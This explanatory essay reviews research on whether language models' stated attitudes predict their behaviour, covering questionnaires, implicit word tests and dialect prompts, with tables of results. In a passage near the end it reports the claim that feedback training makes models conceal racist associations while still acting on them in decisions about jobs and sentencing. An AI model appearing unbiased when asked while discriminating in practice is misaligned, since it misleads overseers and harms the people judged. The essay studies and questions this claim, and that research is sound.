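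If an attitude has a correlation of 0.2 with any single act, and the acts have a correlation of 0.1 with each other, the attitude's correlation with the total rises to 0.46 for ten acts and 0.61 for a hundred. Someone may miss a religious service because of a cold or a late bus, and pooling many acts cancels out such accidents. A chatbot's reference letter also depends partly on chance, so a single unenthusiastic letter for a woman is poor evidence of how the chatbot evaluates women.

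Attitudes also predict behaviour better when the questions are about that specific behaviour. *Progress on theory of planned behavior research* sets out Ajzen's principle that measures of attitude and behaviour should match in target, action, context and time. For example, according to *Attitude theory and measurement in implementation science*, people's attitudes to doctors are unlikely to predict whether they get a flu vaccination, while their attitudes to getting vaccinated predict it better.

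People's stated intentions aren't a safe substitute for measures of what they do. *Psychological Predictors of Energy Saving Behavior* pooled earlier studies and found that attitudes correlated at 0.57 with intentions to save energy and at 0.31 with the savings people reported. The estimate for actual behaviour was 0.34, but its margin of error ran from −0.10 to 0.67, so there may have been no relationship. A chatbot's answer to "Would you recommend her?" is closer to a stated intention than to an actual recommendation.

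### Questionnaires and behaviour in 17 models

Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025), in *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, gave 17 models three questionnaires that psychologists use on people, and set each model a task in which the same quality might show:

| Questionnaire | Task | What counted as more of the quality |
|---|---|---|
| Sexism | Write reference letters for men and women | Larger differences in words that fit gender stereotypes |
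| Racism | Recommend neighbourhoods to users who differ only in race | Better-off neighbourhoods for white users |
| Morality, in five parts such as care and authority | Give advice on everyday dilemmas | Advice that upholds the value in question |

When Jung and colleagues reworded the questionnaire items, most models kept their answers about as often as 150 American participants did. Changing a colon to a question mark at the end of the prompt left at least three-quarters of most models' answers unchanged. But reversing the order of the answer options, which adds no information, had a much larger effect. Llama 3.1 8B kept only 28 per cent of its answers about racism, and Qwen 2.5 7B kept 19 per cent of its answers about sexism. Random answers on a six-point scale would match about 17 per cent of the time.

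The questionnaire scores also correlated with each other much as they do in people. Models that scored higher on sexism tended to score higher on racism (a rank correlation of 0.47), and those that put more weight on fairness tended to score lower on hostile sexism (−0.37). A general tendency to agree with questionnaire items might help explain the positive correlation, but not the negative one.

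None of this carried over to behaviour. Jung and colleagues dropped one model that couldn't follow the task instructions. Among the other 16, the correlations between score and behaviour were negative or weakly positive. For sexism and racism they were negative, so models that behaved worse tended to get better scores. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored low on sexism, yet its letters for women were full of phrases such as "warm and generous spirit". Within a family of models, larger models tended to give less racist answers but more racially skewed housing advice.

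Jung and colleagues suggest that a statement such as "Women are too easily offended" triggers safeguards that a request for a letter does not. Ajzen's principle offers another explanation, since agreeing with a claim about women in general and choosing adjectives for one student are different actions in different contexts, with partly different targets.

The negative correlations are less certain than the failure to find positive ones. With 16 models, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.5 in either direction before chance becomes an unlikely explanation, and several of the models are closely related. Each quality also had only one task. Because the correlations compare models with each other, they can't show whether an attitude guides behaviour within any one model.

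Still, an employer couldn't use these questionnaires to choose the model that writes the fairest letters. Mirrored statements about groups cancel out a model's tendency to agree, but they don't show how it would treat an applicant either.

### A famous name on a thin file

Models can judge a person quite consistently when a file describes that person in detail. *How Do Large Language Models Judge Social Attraction?* (Mahmud, Ullah and colleagues, 2026) had 34 models rate how likeable 12 invented students seemed. On a seven-point scale, students with mostly good qualities averaged 6.16, those with mixed qualities 4.70, and those with mostly bad ones 2.93. Repeated ratings barely differed. In a second experiment, 14 models rated six employee profiles, and switching the gender of the names and pronouns moved the average only from 4.22 to 4.21. The models could not have had earlier attitudes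 to these people, so the ratings must have come largely from the qualities described.

Wang and Song (2026), in *When the Text Is Silent*, studied applicants whose files contained almost nothing. They took 995 of the people with the most-viewed pages on English Wikipedia and gave their names to job applicants described only by their hobbies. Three models rated each applicant's suitability for leadership from 1 to 10, with instructions to use only the file. These are the average rating for an ordinary invented name and the changes from it:

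| What the file contained | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Gemini 3.8 Flash | GPT-5.6 Luna |
|---|---|---|---|
| An ordinary name | 5.00 | 1.08 | 4.70 |
| A public figure's exact name | 0.00 | +0.28 | +0.22 |
| An ordinary name, and a mention of once meeting the figure at an airport | −0.01 | 0.00 | +0.19 |
| An ordinary name, and a mention of being a fan of the figure | 0.00 | +0.02 | −0.11 |

Using only the figure's first name or surname had no reliable effect, and a slight misspelling of the full name added 0.06, but only in Gemini. Wang and Song had set aside 695 of the figures to check their first results. Gemini's increase appeared again in this group, at 0.30. GPT-5.6 Luna's fell to 0.15 and was no longer statistically reliable after they corrected for the number of comparisons. As with the job candidates who praised a rival chatbot, differences this small could still decide between two nearly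 identical files.

The increase could come from the model's attitude toward the public figure or from its memory of what the figure has done. GPT-5.6 Luna drew on memory in other parts of the study. When told only that Sheryl Crow liked long walks and kept a vegetable garden, it gave her occupation as entertainment. When a text didn't mention an occupation, it supplied the celebrity's real one 17 per cent of the time, but never did so for the invented names.

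Gemini's higher leadership ratings for famous names could reflect something it remembered about them rather than an attitude, even though it always answered "cannot determine" when asked for the occupation, age or country. The leadership scale had only numbers, so a memory could have influenced a rating without appearing in those other answers. The effect also seems to come from a minority of names. If Gemini gave whole-number ratings, an average of about 1.36 means that at least 64 per cent of the famous names got the lowest possible score.

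Memory seems the more likely explanation. The list included 123 people from politics, and someone who remembers that an applicant's namesake ran a country might rate the applicant higher for leadership without approving of the namesake. An attitude would also be favourable to some figures and unfavourable to others, so an average over 995 of them reveals little about it. Researchers could choose two former prime ministers, one whom the model rates highly and one whom it doesn't, and have it rate the leadership and kindness of applicants who share their names. Both names should raise the leadership ratings by similar amounts if the model is using its memory of their careers. If it is using its attitudes, the admired name should raise both ratings and the disliked name should lower both.

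Both explanations fit the airport sentence less well, because it doesn't suggest that the applicant shares any of the celebrity's qualities. In GPT-5.6 Luna, it raised leadership ratings by 0.19 on thin files but lowered them by 0.25 on detailed ones. If a liking for the celebrity had carried over to the applicant, both ratings should have moved in the same direction.

GPT-5.6 Luna stopped filling in remembered occupations when an added sentence warned that the applicant might merely share a celebrity's name. Repeating the leadership ratings with this warning would help show why they increased. If the increase disappeared, the model had probably been treating the applicant as the celebrity. If it remained, the name itself might evoke a favourable evaluation, as Fazio's definition of an attitude requires.

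### Direct and indirect measures

Researchers can measure an attitude directly, by asking for the evaluation, or indirectly, by inferring it from performance on some other task. Psychologists developed indirect measures partly because people may not admit to a prejudice. In the best-known indirect measure, the Implicit Association Test, people use two keys to sort words and names into categories. If they are faster when "flower" and "pleasant" share a key than when "flower" and "unpleasant" do, they presumably associate flowers with pleasantness.

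Bai, Wang and colleagues (2024) turned this into a word test for chatbots in *Measuring Implicit Bias in Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models*. As in Lehr and colleagues' experiments, the model writes one of two names after each word. The score is the share of one name's words that fit the stereotype, plus the same share for the other name, minus 1. In an example with seven words about weddings and home and seven about offices, Julia gets six domestic words and two office words, and Ben gets one domestic word and five office words. The score is 6/8 + 5/6 − 1 = 0.58, where 0 means no bias and 1 means every word fits the stereotype.

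GPT-4 had done well on direct tests, correctly declining to guess 98 per cent of the time when a question didn't contain enough information to say which of two people had done something wrong. But in the word test, it put "white" after all eight pleasant words and "black" after all eight unpleasant ones. Across eight models, Bai and colleagues found bias on 19 of 21 stereotypes. In 2026, *Implicit Bias in LLMs for Transgender Populations* reported a similar split in seven models. In word tests in English and Spanish, they mostly paired bad words with "transgender", although they showed no bias when asked directly.

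The words "black" and "white" exaggerate the result, because English speakers also use "black" for grim things unrelated to race. Bai and colleagues found less bias when they used African or Arab personal names, and none with Asian or Hispanic ones.

The researchers also had the models make decisions. In one task, GPT-4 wrote short profiles of a Black and a white job candidate, then recommended one for an executive post and the other for a secretarial one. It tended to recommend the Black candidate for the secretarial post. The models' decisions were biased on 19 of the 21 stereotypes, though less strongly than their word pairings. The bias shrank when GPT-4 considered one person at a time. Mahmud and colleagues' models also rated one profile at a time, so they might be less even-handed about gender if they compared a man and a woman directly.

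To see whether associations predict decisions, Bai and colleagues had GPT-4 pair words and then make a related decision in the same prompt. Each one-point rise in the association score multiplied the odds of a discriminatory decision by 2.68, enough to turn an even chance into 73 per cent. But GPT-4 could read its own word pairs when it made the decision. Having just written "Julia" after "wedding", it may have continued the pattern when choosing who should lead a workshop on weddings. Running the tasks in separate conversations would remove this possibility.

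### What the word test measures

Researchers often call the results of such tests "implicit attitudes", but an indirect procedure does not necessarily reveal an automatic process. In *Comparing Implicit and Explicit Language Attitudes toward the Dutch multiethnolect Straattaal*, Oldenhof, Rosseel and colleagues (2026) examined the difference using Straattaal, a variety of Dutch that takes words from several migrant languages, such as "doekoe" for money. They gave 83 people the Implicit Association Test and asked them directly, with sliders, what they associated with Straattaal and with Standard Dutch. Seven language models took the word test and answered the same direct questions.

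People strongly associated Straattaal with a migration background on both measures, but a person's score on one hardly predicted their score on the other (a correlation of 0.19). In the models the correlation was 0.58, or 0.67 when the word test named the language varieties and groups. Oldenhof and colleagues suggest that people's automatic and deliberate processes are partly separate, while a model's two answers may draw on the same learned associations.

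The higher correlation may also come from the roles the models were given. It covers the seven models with no role, as a Straattaal speaker and as a non-speaker. Telling a model to answer as a speaker weakened the association on both measures, which would create a correlation even if the models didn't otherwise differ consistently. The correlation within each condition would be more informative.

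A further experiment gives more reason to doubt the word "implicit". Forty people took the models' version of the word test, and in 100 of 160 runs they gave every Straattaal word to the person with a migrant name and every standard word to the other person. They had probably noticed the two kinds of word and sorted them deliberately. *Do Large Language Models Walk Their Talk?*, a 2025 study of 24 models, similarly advises treating scores on its own word test of altruism as associations between meanings, not unconscious attitudes.

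Linking Straattaal with migrants is also a belief about who speaks it, and doesn't require disliking them. Oldenhof and colleagues measured evaluation separately with a 100-point slider, on which people rated Straattaal 44 points more negatively than Standard Dutch. When the seven models were asked to answer as Straattaal speakers, their ratings on this slider moved by 56 points, and all seven preferred Straattaal. Their direct association of Straattaal with migrants moved by only 12 points. So the belief changed little with the role, while the evaluation seems to have depended mainly on the role.

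### Judging speakers by their dialect

Researchers can use dialect to suggest a group without naming it. In *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality*, Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) gave models tweets in African American English, such as one beginning "I be so happy when I wake up", and versions in standard American English. The models then predicted what the speaker was like.

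When Hofmann and colleagues asked GPT-4 directly about African Americans, its top adjectives included "passionate", "intelligent" and "ambitious". For speakers of African American English, its top adjectives included "suspicious", "aggressive" and "ignorant". The models also gave these speakers less prestigious jobs than speakers of standard English, and in hypothetical trials convicted them and sentenced them to death more often. Hofmann and colleagues found that a general dislike of dialects, or of any departure from standard English, could not adequately explain the results. They concluded that training with human feedback teaches models to conceal racism while leaving it in place.

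Abdullah and Orji (2026), in *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions*, tested ten open-weight models with 260 sentences in four varieties of English, asking about the speaker as a tenant, a neighbour or a roommate. All ten models gave negative adjectives a higher probability for African American English and Nigerian Pidgin than for standard American English. Nigerian Standard English, which educated Nigerians use in formal settings, did better than standard American English when the speaker was a prospective tenant, but worse as the relationship became closer.

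A single attitude to Nigerians can't easily explain this, because both Nigerian varieties point to the same nationality. The models also seem to respond to prestige and, as Ajzen's principle would suggest, to context. However, the study measured the probabilities of adjectives, not who would get the flat. A language model wrote the Nigerian sentences, though two native speakers checked them.

Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026), in *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, had three models rate 2,019 pairs of tweets on 12 traits, such as intelligence and rudeness. The models favoured standard English when they rated the tweets separately, and usually favoured it more when they saw both versions together. In DeepSeek-V3, the difference in ratings grew by about half on average.

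If training had taught the models to conceal a prejudice, they should show less bias when the prompt names the dialect. This happened to some extent with single tweets, where DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.1 8B were less biased. In side-by-side comparisons, naming the dialect made DeepSeek-V3 and a small OpenAI model more biased. But the prompt named a dialect, not a race, and the models rated the content of each tweet rather than its author, so a rule against disparaging African Americans may not cover calling a tweet incoherent.

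### A hidden attitude or two different measures

A gap between what a model says about a group and how it treats the group's members could have two explanations. The model may have an unfavourable attitude that a trained rule keeps out of its direct answers. Or the tests may measure different things. Answers to a direct question would then reflect a principle of equality, results on a word test would reflect which words usually appear together, and results on a dialect test would reflect what a way of writing suggests about the writer. These results need not come from a single evaluation of the group.

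Psychologists have the same dispute about people. Apsel and Jones (2026), in *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models*, recount that researchers traditionally took the Implicit Association Test to reveal unconscious personal attitudes, while a growing number think it reflects what people have often seen or heard together. They gave Bai and colleagues' word test to models with and without reasoning:

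| Models | Average bias without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT | 0.41 | 0.13 |
| Claude | 0.59 | 0.18 |
| Gemini | 0.52 | 0.49 |
| Llama | 0.46 | 0.46 |

The Claude figures are the clearest evidence of an effect because they compare the same model with reasoning switched on and off, while the GPT figures compare two different models.

Apsel and Jones also tested words such as "cause", which isn't negative in itself but often appears near words like "damage". Reasoning didn't reduce these associations, so it doesn't weaken associations in general. In Claude, it seems to bring in a rule specifically about social prejudice. *Could you be wrong* (2025) similarly reports that ChatGPT pointed out the bias in its own word pairs when asked to reflect on them. But such a rule would change the answers whether it was overriding a dislike of a group or a habit of pairing words, so these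 results don't show which of the two the model had.

The older models that Hofmann and colleagues tested provide better evidence. GPT-2, RoBERTa and T5 had no training with human feedback, yet they too described African Americans more favourably when asked directly than when judging the dialect. Training in concealment can't have created that gap, although it may have widened it in later models. At least part of the gap therefore seems to arise because the two tests measure different things.

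Several experiments could separate the explanations more cleanly:

| Experiment | If there is a hidden attitude | If the measures capture different things |
|---|---|---|
| Refer to the same group by its name, by typical personal names and by dialect | Treatment is worse with every cue | Treatment depends on the cue |
| Ask the model how most people would pair the words | Its own pairs can differ from its prediction | Its own pairs match its prediction |
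| Steer the model's activity only where the group appears | Word pairs and treatment change together | One can change without the other |
| Measure associations and treatment in separate conversations | Associations predict many kinds of treatment | Associations predict only tasks with similar wording |

The last experiment should compare many groups within one model, which avoids the problem with Jung and colleagues' comparison between models. If d is the model's direct rating of a group, i its score on an indirect test and t how well it treats the group's members, researchers can fit

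t = c + αd + βi + u

Here c, α and β are constants, and u is the part the two measures don't explain. Suppose a model gives every group the same direct rating, but writes colder letters, recommends poorer neighbourhoods and offers worse jobs to members of groups that score low on the indirect test. Then β would be well above zero for all three tasks, and a hidden attitude would be the simplest explanation. If β were high for jobs but near zero for letters and housing, the indirect test would be measuring something specific to work.

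If one attitude causes all the unfair treatment, changing it should improve every task, but if separate associations are responsible, developers will have to find and test each one. Kondapally and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B to give both versions of a tweet the same scores. This reduced the gap on some traits when the model rated tweets separately, but the improvement didn't carry over consistently to side-by-side comparisons. Separate associations would produce that result, but so would training that had only partly worked.
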